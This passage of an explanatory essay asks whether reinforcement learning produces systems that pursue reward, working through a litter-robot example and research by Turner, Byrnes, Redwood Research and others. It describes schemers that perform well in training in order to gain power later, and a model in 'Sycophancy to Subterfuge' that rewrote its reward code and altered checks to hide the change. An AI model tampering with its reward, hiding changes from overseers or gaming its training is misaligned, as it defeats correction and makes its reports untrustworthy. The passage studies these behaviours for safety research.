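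If the reward button now comes within reach for the first time, the planner presses it as soon as it predicts more reward from pressing than from clearing litter, even though it has never pressed a button before.

A robot trained to clear litter might also be able to get reward by pressing a button. Its policy doesn't calculate which action would earn the most reward unless training happened to build that calculation. Each update involves only the action the robot took, so a button press it never tried gets no direct reinforcement, however large the reward would have been. If the network gives the press a probability of one in a million, the robot will probably clear a lot of litter before it presses the button by accident.

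One might suspect that this is merely bad luck in sampling, and that a more thorough algorithm would find the button. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed an idealized version of training in which every possible output counts towards the update, including those that nobody sampled. In the simplest case, where outputs have nothing in common, the push on an output's logit is

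$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Let the robot clear litter with probability 0.5 for a reward of 0.9, wait with probability 0.499 for nothing, and press the button with probability 0.001 for a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.451. The push towards litter is $0.5 \times 0.449 \approx 0.22$ and the push towards the button is $0.001 \times 0.549 \approx 0.0005$, about 400 times weaker, even though the button pays more.

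Shang and colleagues proved that such training can get stuck around mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. They also proved that changing the rewards of sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affects the resulting policy. The threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so this guarantee is of little use for very long runs. The proofs also assume a single situation and a policy much simpler than a real network.

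Training can also make the robot more likely to press the reward button by rewarding similar outputs. Suppose the robot opens its bins by pressing a pedal, and the network treats pedals and buttons as somewhat alike. In the formula for this case, each output also gets a share of the push on similar outputs. If the similarity between clearing litter and pressing the button is 0.2, on a scale where each output's similarity to itself is 1, the button gains $0.2 \times 0.22 \approx 0.045$ from the litter, about 80 times what it gains from its own reward. This robot would become more likely to press the reward button almost entirely because it had learned to press pedals.

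### What the algorithm maximizes and what the policy pursues

Turner, who had written a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, recalled that he himself used to believe that reward was what a trained agent was trying to maximize. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, from July 2022, he made three claims against that belief:

- The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't make reward the thing a trained system pursues.
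- Reward functions do not state goals. They are schedules for reinforcing some kinds of behaviour over others.
- Deep reinforcement learning will not produce systems that intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal.

The training algorithm's objective need not be the policy's goal. Williams described the objective of his learning system as a search through all possible settings of the network's weights for one where expected reward is highest. His theorem shows that the algorithm moves towards this target on average. The policy is whatever network the search has reached so far. The update rule doesn't require that network to represent reward, or to choose reward over litter in a park where pursuing one requires different actions from pursuing the other.

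The word "agent" can mean the network alone or the network together with the algorithm that is changing it. Someone who says that a reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward may therefore be right about the algorithm and wrong about the network. Turner's title can lead readers to make the opposite mistake, because it suggests that there is only one optimization target. He credits an earlier post, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the point that training uses reward to optimize an agent, but the agent does not necessarily optimize for reward.

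*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay from December 2022, was written to restate part of Turner's argument in plainer language. People often explain reinforcement learning as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The essay's alternative is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from the ones that do, and kill the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever eaten a biscuit. If the network were conscious, it would experience training as a series of awakenings with no memory, each with slightly different inclinations from the last. The breeding analogy is loose, because gradient training adjusts one network in small steps instead of selecting among many, but it correctly shows that reward can shape behavior without being something the network receives.

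A common worry about human feedback is that models will learn to deceive people to get more reward. The essay then revises this worry into two possibilities. Trainers may reinforce deceptive behaviour that fooled them, with no goal involved. Or training may favour a network that plans towards an internal goal closely correlated with reward, and that network may deceive people to reach it.

However, *Models Don't "Get Reward"* also claims it should be obvious that no learned goal will be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. This doesn't follow. The litter robot doesn't get the number from the receiver, but it can see the person's thumb on the button, and a network could learn to care about that. People wanted children long before anyone had heard of genes, and some people who have heard of genes now care about passing them on. A reader of the essay also pointed out that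 designers can feed the reward to the model, though common methods don't.

### Whether a reward function states a goal

Turner's claim that reward functions do not state goals is harder to settle with algebra. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Similarly, adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The update rule is therefore equally compatible with reading rewards as a ranking of outcomes that the algorithm tries to improve on and with reading them as inputs that determine how each update changes the policy.

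Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, raised a similar doubt in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He asked what it adds to say that reward is not an objective if everyone agrees that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing what a network computes. He thought the dispute was about terminology. Turner answered that the terminology misleads people about the mechanism, and compared it to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk seems right that the two descriptions predict the same training run. Turner's complaint is about the inferences people draw from the word "objective", and some of those inferences were bad.

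There is better support for the more modest claim that one often can't infer the designers' goal from the rewards they give. Turner's essay gives reward shaping as the most prominent example. A beginner robot may take weeks to drop its first wrapper in a bin by chance, so the person starts pressing the button when it picks one up. She rewards this as a step towards getting the wrapper in the bin, though she doesn't value it for its own sake.

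*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the outcome can be if something does maximize the resulting rewards. Its example has three states, which can be described using the park robot. The robot searches for litter, which takes 15 steps on average and gives a reward of 0 per step. It then holds a wrapper, which gives −1 per step because it uses battery, and finally drops the wrapper in the bin, which gives 20. A robot that drops each wrapper promptly earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, and no other policy earns more.

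Suppose the person's rewards match these values except that she gives 2 for each step with a wrapper in the claw. The prompt robot now collects 22 every 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step. A robot that picks up one wrapper and holds it forever collects 2 per step, but by the person's real standard it scores −1 per step, the worst possible result. Holding the wrapper collects more than the prompt robot does whenever the reward for holding it is above 1.25 per step.

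Marklund and colleagues define the general error as mixing reward with value:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

Here $r$ is what the person wants for its own sake, $V_*$ measures how good each state's prospects are if the agent acts well, and $\hat r$ is the reward function the agent is given to maximize. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only change the reward's scale and zero point, and $\beta$ measures how much of $V_*$ has leaked into $\hat r$. With the numbers from the park example, a leak of about 13% makes holding the wrapper the best policy. Marklund and colleagues proved that as the final outcome becomes more valuable and the search becomes longer, even a slight leak produces the worst result.

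They also explained why rewards learned from people's choices tend to have this leak. Suppose a person compares two short clips, one where the robot picks up a wrapper and one where it drives past. She prefers the first because of what she expects to happen next. A common method of learning rewards assumes that she judged only what the clips show, so it attributes her preference to the pickup itself. They proved that, for comparisons between single steps from the same state and with unlimited data, the learned reward function equals $V_*$ plus a constant. The function then reflects how good she thinks the prospects are, without distinguishing her ends from her means.

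All of this concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward, so it applies directly to the planner. The trained robot would end up holding wrappers only if it sometimes lingered during training and the extra presses reinforced the lingering. The theorem about slight leaks covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They assume that a correct function $r$ expresses the person's goals, and examine what happens when the rewards depart from it. Their analysis therefore supports Turner's warning about inferring goals from the rewards people actually use, but not the stronger view that rewards cannot express goals at all. The results of Bowling and colleagues on which preferences a reward can encode count against that stronger view.

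### Turner's prediction about trained systems

Turner predicts that trained systems won't primarily pursue reward. His main argument concerns credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends, where the taste triggers a reward in her brain. She got there by thinking about her friends, the nearby shop and the slice in front of her, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and repetition could eventually make her care about reward for its own sake. Turner regarded this as a possible path to a reward optimizer, but saw no reason to expect it by default.

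Turner applied the same reasoning to an AI that puts away trash while a person presses a button to reinforce its decisions. Suppose the AI works out that pressing the button would reinforce its decision to press it. It's hard to see why this would lead the AI to press the button when its past decisions were all about trash. Turner anticipated the question of why early systems wouldn't think about reward and have those thoughts reinforced, and responded by asking why they wouldn't think about the colour of the walls. He also proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to strip away its pleasant associations.

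REINFORCE assigns credit crudely. In the version Williams gave for longer episodes, a single reward arrives at the end and scales the update for every action in the episode. If a robot flashed its headlight while driving to a bin, the reward reinforces the flashing as much as the driving. The difference emerges only over many episodes, because the robot also earns rewards with the headlight off, and those updates cancel out the ones that favored flashing.

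The rule can also strengthen connections that played no part in a decision. For a simple unit in a network, Williams's formula changes the weight on each input by

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)\,x_j$$

where $y$ is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, $p$ was its probability of firing, and $x_j$ is the strength of the input. Imagine that the unit starts the motors. One input comes from a wrapper detector with a large weight, and another from a detector for "the person has her thumb on the button" with a weight of zero. Both detectors are active when the robot drives and the person presses. Both weights then rise by the same amount, although the thumb had no influence on the choice.

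In November 2022 Turner corrected this part of the essay, which had described policy-gradient reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. He wrote that this wasn't true in general, and the revised text describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction somewhat weakens the credit-assignment argument, because a detector related to reward can gain influence over the robot before the robot has ever made a decision for the sake of reward. If the person presses the button only when she is watching, the robot may well end up working only when she is watching. But that is still different from preferring the button to a clean park. The same rule would also give influence to anything else that reliably accompanied the rewarded actions, such as blue walls.

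### Guarantees that don't hold outside the textbook

Turner also addressed convergence theorems, which seem to imply that training will produce a reward maximizer. These theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm must reach the best policy for its reward function. His example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry using the values of neighbouring states.

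Suppose a robot is four steps from a button that gives a reward of 10 and near some litter that gives 1. Either one ends the episode, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. After one round of updates, the square next to the button is worth 10. After two rounds, the square before that is worth 9, and after four, heading for the button from the robot's own square is worth 7.29. That is more than 1, so the robot heads for the button, even though it has never been near it. In Turner's version, there is a large reward for taking drugs on the other side of the world, and after enough updates the learner heads there.

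He argued that real learners don't meet the conditions. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one will leave most actions untried, including wireheading. People also learn from reward, and most of them never go to great lengths to get cocaine.

This argument removes the theorem's guarantee that the robot will find the button, but a particular robot still might, depending on what it happens to try. Turner acknowledged that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, so he advised keeping the button away from the AI until it could understand what pressing would do to it.

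He expected that by then the AI would decline to press the button. A system that already cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then get put away. This is Bostrom's argument for goal retention, applied to a learned goal that reward would otherwise change. The REINFORCE formula does not guarantee that a network will have such a goal or consult it before pressing the button.

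Turner accepted that AIXI would take control of its reward, but considered this irrelevant in practice because he knew of no reason to think that real trained systems approach AIXI in the limit. He did expect generally intelligent learners to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and allowed that some training algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. He was also unsure whether one can describe changes to a network's parameters in everyday terms such as "be more likely to eat pizza in similar situations".

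In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods don't plan with a model of the environment. The note therefore excludes the planner in the park and trained systems whose designers combine a learned model with a search for high reward. It doesn't address what a model-free method might build inside the network. Turner had also already written that he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

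## Analysis of training: when a system could come to pursue reward

Turner's limits on his claim leave open several ways a system could come to pursue reward. Other writers have argued that this could happen because the system plans, because it already knows about reward when training begins, or because training keeps whatever earns the most reward.

### Searching for predicted reward

DeepMind's MuZero, a program from 2019, learns a model of the game it is playing and uses the model to search through possible moves. It scores a line of play by adding up the rewards it predicts for those moves and its estimate of the rewards that will follow. This scoring is built into the search by design, so nobody has to look inside the network for something that represents reward.

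The essayist Gwern Branwen made this objection to Turner in forum comments, asking in what sense a tree search does not optimize reward. His main example was AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which estimates the value of positions with a network and corrects the estimates by searching ahead. With enough search, it reaches the end of the game and errors in the estimates no longer matter. Gwern therefore regarded the network as a cache that reduces the search needed. He also pointed out that such programs get the same reward for a narrow win as for a crushing one, so when they are ahead they give up territory to make the win safer.

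Turner agreed that tree search optimizes reward, but he denied that this describes AlphaZero as a whole. Its search relies on a learned evaluator, which might have learned to score highly something that had correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. He would accept Gwern's description if AlphaZero chose its moves mostly by searching on the reward itself.

Who is right depends on how far ahead the system searches. Suppose a robot's evaluator rates a wrapper in the claw at 5, although the wrapper will bring only one button press, worth 1. The robot uses the mistaken 5 if its search stops when the claw closes, but if the search continues to the end of the shift, it counts the presses and gets 1. AlphaZero can correct many such errors because it has the exact rules of Go. A robot in a park has only a rough model and can't search very far, so its choices depend more on the evaluator.

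AlphaZero's model also leaves out the computer that stores the game's result. No line of play it considers includes tampering with that record, so it does not plan to do so, even though its algorithm aims at reward.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like brains do, emphasizes the evaluator more. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers agents that judge a new plan with a learned value function, because the actual reward comes only after they act. Training moves this function's estimates towards the actual rewards, but the two can differ for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes also gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because of what she currently expects taking it would lead to. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, and Byrnes describes this as editing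 their reward function to agree with their value function.

This supports Turner's claim that an agent's aim can differ from reward, even when the agent plans. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because once an agent has carried out a plan to edit its reward function or copy itself to another computer, it is too late to correct the value function.

Byrnes nevertheless argues in *Reward button alignment* that if programmers connect the reward to a physical button, a brain-like agent will generally end up wanting someone to press it. He compares the button to a drug that the agent has already tried a few times. The two claims are compatible, because what the agent values depends on its experience. In the park, a press comes just before every reward, while a wrapper in the bin earns a reward only if the person is awake. If she is awake 90% of the time, a binned wrapper predicts a reward of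 0.9 and a press predicts 1. A robot that learns these values will care about wrappers mainly because they lead to presses. But it may see no value in rewiring its receiver to produce the same signal, since that has never happened before, and its goal would then be the button press rather than the number the receiver registers.

### How far this applies to language models

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, and the models write without tree search. Byrnes treats language models as different from the agents he worries about. In pretraining, a model that sees an "a" come next in a text becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so it imitates people without needing any desire to do so. In April 2025, Byrnes thought that the abilities of language models came overwhelmingly from pretraining, with a small but increasing part from reinforcement learning.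 Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that every frontier laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning, so language models' reliance on pretraining is now a weaker reason to treat them as an exception.

Gwern also argued that, even if no designer builds in search, a training method that doesn't plan can produce a network that does something like planning. In his example, REINFORCE trains a network to choose the left of two levers, which gives a reward. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left. A second network learns by the same method but receives its past rewards as an input, and the levers are swapped repeatedly during its training. After training ends, with its weights fixed, this network responds to a swap by picking the wrong lever a few times and then switching.

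The second network should switch levers once a swap is more likely than not. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has just swapped them. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. The odds of a swap are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth. A litter robot with this ability would start stacking chairs soon after the person stopped rewarding it for litter, like the planner and unlike the shaped robot.

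The claim can therefore fail even when it is restricted to model-free training. But the example requires that the network see its rewards and that the source of reward keep moving. Language models usually don't see their rewards, although one that writes code can often see whether the tests passed. The second network might also have learned only when to change levers. Gwern noted that a one-line rule could replace it at this task, and such a rule would not lead a robot to an unfamiliar button. He has also made the stronger claim that language models actually optimize reward, which the lever example doesn't establish.

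Developers can also add a search outside the network. If a language model writes 16 answers and the system returns the one that a scoring program rates highest, the combined system chooses by predicted reward, whatever the network itself pursues.

### A model that has already read about reward

Turner argued in 2022 that for reward to become a system's main goal, thoughts about reward would probably have to be among the first that training reinforced. But a new learner wouldn't know about reward, so it would have no such thoughts. Similarly, people come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

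Turner withdrew this argument in a later essay on his website, TurnTrout. When he wrote the original, he had been imagining a robot that people train with a button. A language model has read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about it could be present from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, on three grounds:

- Pretraining text contains the stereotype that smart AIs are always after reward. A model that later identifies itself as a smart AI may act out the stereotype.
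- It seems much easier to give a language model a chosen priority than he had expected. Developers could tell it to put reward first, or include that instruction when it generates its training examples and remove it when they train on them.
- Since models already have the concept of reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency to seek it.

The ease of setting priorities matters mostly to developers who want a reward optimizer, though it would also help those who want a model to put the task first. The other grounds make it more plausible that a reward optimizer would arise by accident. Turner still predicts that this won't happen. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a system choosing reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time in diverse settings. The preference would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations,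 and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He made a separate prediction about whether such a preference would appear even without the stereotypes in the pretraining text.

A model that knows about reward doesn't necessarily use that knowledge to make choices. Training reinforces a thought only if it occurs while the model is working and good results tend to follow, so a rare thought gets little reinforcement. If a model has two ways of working, the average push towards the better one is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability that the model uses it. A habit of asking what the grader wants would therefore grow about nine times as fast at first in a model that starts with it in 10% of its answers as in one that starts with it in 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer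 dynamics". It also helps developers, since a strong initial habit of doing what users ask would have the same head start.

### The argument from selection

A simpler argument leaves out what the system knows. Training keeps whatever earns the most reward, and a system that aims at reward should be good at earning it, so training should tend to produce systems that aim at reward.

Turner had replied in 2022 that the same reasoning applies to everything that occurs alongside reward. Each time the litter robot earned a press, it had also put a wrapper in a bin and emptied its claw, so training would favour a robot that cared about any of these things. He compared this to evolution, which selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes but did not make passing on genes most people's main goal.

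The reply is convincing as long as the person grades accurately, because a robot that cares about litter then earns as much reward as one that cares about presses. But if she sometimes rewards a bin that only looks full, the robot that cares about presses can earn more. The analogy is also imperfect, because people's ancestors had no idea what genes were, while language models have already learned about reward before this kind of training starts.

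In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two reasons a system might want reward. A terminal training-gamer wants to do well in training for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants to do well as a means to something else. An instrumental training-gamer might perform well so that its developers will not change it, and then use its position to gain power. People often call this scheming. A robot might fill a park's bins for a year because it wants to control the park after the person checking on it stops.

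### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, which treats these possibilities together. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes the method. The follow-up begins with cognitive patterns, meaning the pieces of a system's thinking that drive its behaviour. A pattern leads to actions, the actions lead to rewards and other consequences, and those consequences affect whether the pattern still has influence after training. The model asks which patterns would do most to bring about their own selection. It gives three main answers:

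- Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue selection as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims and habits that together produce the behaviour training rewards.

In the ideal case, all of these behave identically in training. A system that simply wants to do its tasks belongs in the comparison too, but it earns as much as the others only if the graders reward the task correctly. The differences appear when the situation changes:

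| What drives the robot | During training | Alone with a working button | In charge of the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own sake | Earns the most it can | Presses it | Tries to secure the button if it can |
| Reward as a means to power | Earns the most it can | May leave it alone in case this is a test | Works towards its long-term goal |
| A separate habit for each job | Earns the most it can | Probably drives past | Continues its habits, well or badly |
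| Doing the jobs properly | Earns less when the person grades wrongly | Looks for litter | Does the jobs |

We therefore cannot tell from the training record which robot we have. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer concerns the choice posed by the unattended button, and a schemer might not meet it simply because it is cautious.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) considers which of these patterns would be most likely to emerge. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every situation, so training can always reinforce it. A schemer also has to work out that doing well serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop if that changes. Since training never uses this extra reasoning, it might weaken or never develop, which would leave a fitness-seeker. The argument is modest, because it assumes that the extra reasoning takes up a meaningful amount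 of the network's capacity, and a capable system might work it out again whenever needed.

Reward itself is not a uniquely likely goal on this view. A system could instead want to influence how its developers' AI behaves after training, even if this meant giving up some reward. Or it could care about the return on each action, which is the sum of later rewards with a discount for delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

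Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or 1.05 on the next step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that maximizes total reward waits, because 1.05 is more than 1. A robot that maximizes discounted return takes the 1, because waiting gives a return of only $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$. If training reinforces actions in proportion to return, it favours the second robot. The two goals lead to the same actions when there is a single reward at the end and no discount. Calling both robots "reward-seekers" would hide the difference between their goals.

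### Varied jobs and a fallible grader

The kludge remains the main alternative to a general desire for reward, because a robot with a good habit for each job doesn't need to think about the person's button. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, uses a mathematical model to examine when training would favor thinking about reward. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The system can get better at both approaches, and practice on one task carries over to similar ones. The essay concludes that thinking about reward becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do.

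For example, suppose the litter robot now has many jobs, and in one shift out of 20 the person makes a mistake it could predict. She might think a flower bed has had enough water if its leaves are wet. In that shift, a robot that waters only the roots earns nothing, while one that predicts what will satisfy her wets the leaves and earns 1. Doing every job properly therefore earns an average of 0.95 per shift, compared with 1 for pleasing her. The mistakes have to be predictable, because a robot can't gain anything from presses that are wrong at random.

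Let $p$ be the probability that the robot works by asking what will please her, and use the learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier example. The average change in the logit after each shift is

$$0.2 \times p(1-p) \times (1 - 0.95)$$

If $p$ starts at 1%, it takes about 10,800 shifts to reach 50%. Meanwhile, the separate habits are improving. Suppose that after 1,000 shifts of watering, the robot wets the leaves out of habit, without considering the person. It then earns 1 whether or not it is trying to please her, so trying to please her no longer has an advantage in that job.

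A robot with only one job reaches this point when $p$ is still about 1.1%. Now give it 50 jobs, and assume that whatever it learns about pleasing her in one job carries over completely to the others. The general aim gets reinforcement from all 50, but the habit of wetting leaves improves only while the robot waters flowers. After about 216 shifts in each job, the robot is trying to please her more than half the time, long before its habits catch up. The number of jobs needed for this depends on where $p$ starts:

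| Starting probability of trying to please her | Total shifts to reach a half | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,800 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 101,000 | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,002,000 | 1,002 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires roughly ten times as many jobs. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its own model, where the boundary is close to a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

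The result depends heavily on how often the person makes mistakes. If she made a mistake in one shift in 200 instead of one in 20, a robot starting at 1 in 100 would need 109 jobs, not 11. If she made none, there would be no push towards pleasing her. Variety alone favours general aims over narrow ones, but "do what the person asked for" is just as general as "get her to press the button", so only the grading errors favour the button. Developers can reduce this advantage by grading more accurately. They can also use inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that a model that follows instructions earns just as much reward. Redwood Research mentions this technique as a reason to doubt that fitness-seekers will arise.

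Readers of *Physics of RL* raised other doubts. One pointed out that thinking about reward adds a step. The robot has to learn watering and stacking anyway, so training might do better to improve those skills directly than to have it also work out what the person wants. Another thought the model captured why general patterns might do well, but questioned whether the reinforcement would carry over between tasks. Motives specific to a task might also make good strategies easier to find. The essay itself calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary task skills don't help a system reason about reward. Its author wants to test the model on small trained systems where researchers can measure each quantity.

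There is some evidence that the effect occurs in practice. Højmark and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, an OpenAI model became more sensitive to what it believed its grader preferred. They count a system as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Physics of RL* also counts instrumental reward-seekers. Both definitions therefore include more than systems whose final goal is reward. A robot could meet both and still do excellent work if it worked out what a good grader would want and did that.

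### Telling the motives apart

To identify a system's motive, researchers need a situation in which different motives lead to different choices. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system control of its own training inside an isolated computer. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if its developers then refuse to deploy it. A schemer wants to be deployed, so it has a reason to decline.

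The test works only if the system believes the offer. A robot that suspects the person will take back the button and retrain the robot may leave the button alone, however much it wants reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, from 2026, reports a similar difficulty with an actual model. Almost any interaction led the model to reason at length about what was really being tested, and that reasoning could support nearly any interpretation of its motives. Training against bad results can make the problem worse. If developers penalize the robot each time it takes the button in a test, it may stop wanting the button or just stop believing that the tests are honest.

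Even a reliable test would describe the system only at the time of the test. Mallen's follow-up acknowledges that the selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on what AIs pursue. It compares this to human culture, which accounts for much of what people want and isn't explained by selection in the ancestral environment. Systems with better memory, more communication with one another and some control over their own learning could change their motives after deployment. A robot that wanted button presses at the end of training might want something else after a year of communicating with robots in other parks.

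## Controlled experiments: do trained systems choose reward over the task

To tell whether the litter robot is pursuing litter or button presses, an experimenter has to give it a choice, like the fork in the path, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. She also has to distinguish cheating on the task from changing the reward signal.

Under Turner's published test, a system refutes his prediction only if it chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse contexts, as a result of standard training rather than instructions or demonstrations. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

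The last condition excludes specification gaming. It also makes the test stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only whether the system chooses reward over the task. Suppose the robot leaves the litter to stand beside a stranger who presses the button without requiring any work. It has chosen reward over the task, so it could fit the definition, but it would fail the test because it hasn't interfered with anything.

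### Agents that ran past the reward

The earliest relevant experiments separated reward from something that had always accompanied it in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small networks with PPO to play simple video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

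Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In a game that rewarded opening chests, keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing.

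Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from incompetence by requiring that the agent get little of the actual reward but still behave in a way that fits some reward function better than it fits a policy with no goal. They also found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location. Even this simple agent, then, may not have had a single goal.

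These results count against the assumption that an agent trained on a reward will pursue it, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, its only source of reward. However, the agent saw only the game's pixels. It had no information about the reward signal and no way to alter it, and getting the coin was both the task and the way to earn reward. The experiment therefore shows that reward can fail to become an agent's goal, but it doesn't show what an agent that understands reward would do when reward and the task conflict.

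Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why ordinary training can fail to correct an agent that ignores the coin. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses 10 in that level, which lowers its average reward by only 0.01, so training on the average does little to correct it. Regret-based training instead searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so it would concentrate on that one. In grid-world experiments, such methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly generated levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

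### From flattery to changing the reward

Language models do have a concept of reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from telling users what they wanted to hear to falsifying a record of its work. They then put the model in a setting it had never trained on, where it could alter the code that calculated its reward.

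The paper reports that the model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also altered the checks that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner gives a lower figure, 8 in 33,000, or about 0.02%. He doesn't explain how he counted, but his 8 is close to the 7 trials with a cover-up. The difference matters little to his argument, because both rates are far below 70%.

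Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 experimental studies. They judged this one to be "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, mainly because its artificial series of training tasks may not resemble anything that happens naturally. They also stressed that the tampering persisted despite both retraining against the earlier gaming and training the model to be harmless. They took the low rate of tampering to show that models rarely progress from gaming to tampering spontaneously, not that they are unable to.

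The low rate supports Turner's prediction, as he says, because the model almost never tampered with its reward even though researchers had rewarded it for gaming at every stage. But the experiment gave the model an opportunity to tamper without forcing it to choose between reward and the task. The result also can't distinguish a model that failed to detect the opportunity from one that detected it and had no tendency to use it. The few positive trials are still some evidence that a habit of specification gaming can extend to tampering, so the two behaviours are less independent than their definitions suggest.

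### When the button is within reach during training

Tampering can do much more damage if agents can change their reward throughout training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained small PPO agents on two grid-puzzle tasks. Besides the task reward, the agents received an internal reward, modelled on hunger, whenever one of their several needs fell. They could also take an action that reset the needs directly. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the puzzle unsolved, and they did worse at the task than agents with no internal reward. A modest penalty for using the reset restored task performance.

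In a follow-up, Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search program to choose an internal reward that helped agents learn, then checked whether it would survive a free reset. The internal reward at each step was

$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

where $h_k$ is the level of need $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves $V$ at the start minus $V$ at the end. Since every weight in the chosen reward was positive, an agent could never collect more than the starting value, which was about 0.64. Pressing reset on the first step collected all of it.

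Without the reset, agents solved the puzzle in all 20 training runs. With the reset, they solved it in 4 of 20, and their average success rate during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Late in training, they pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would have pressed it on 14.3%, so they don't seem to have become addicted to it.

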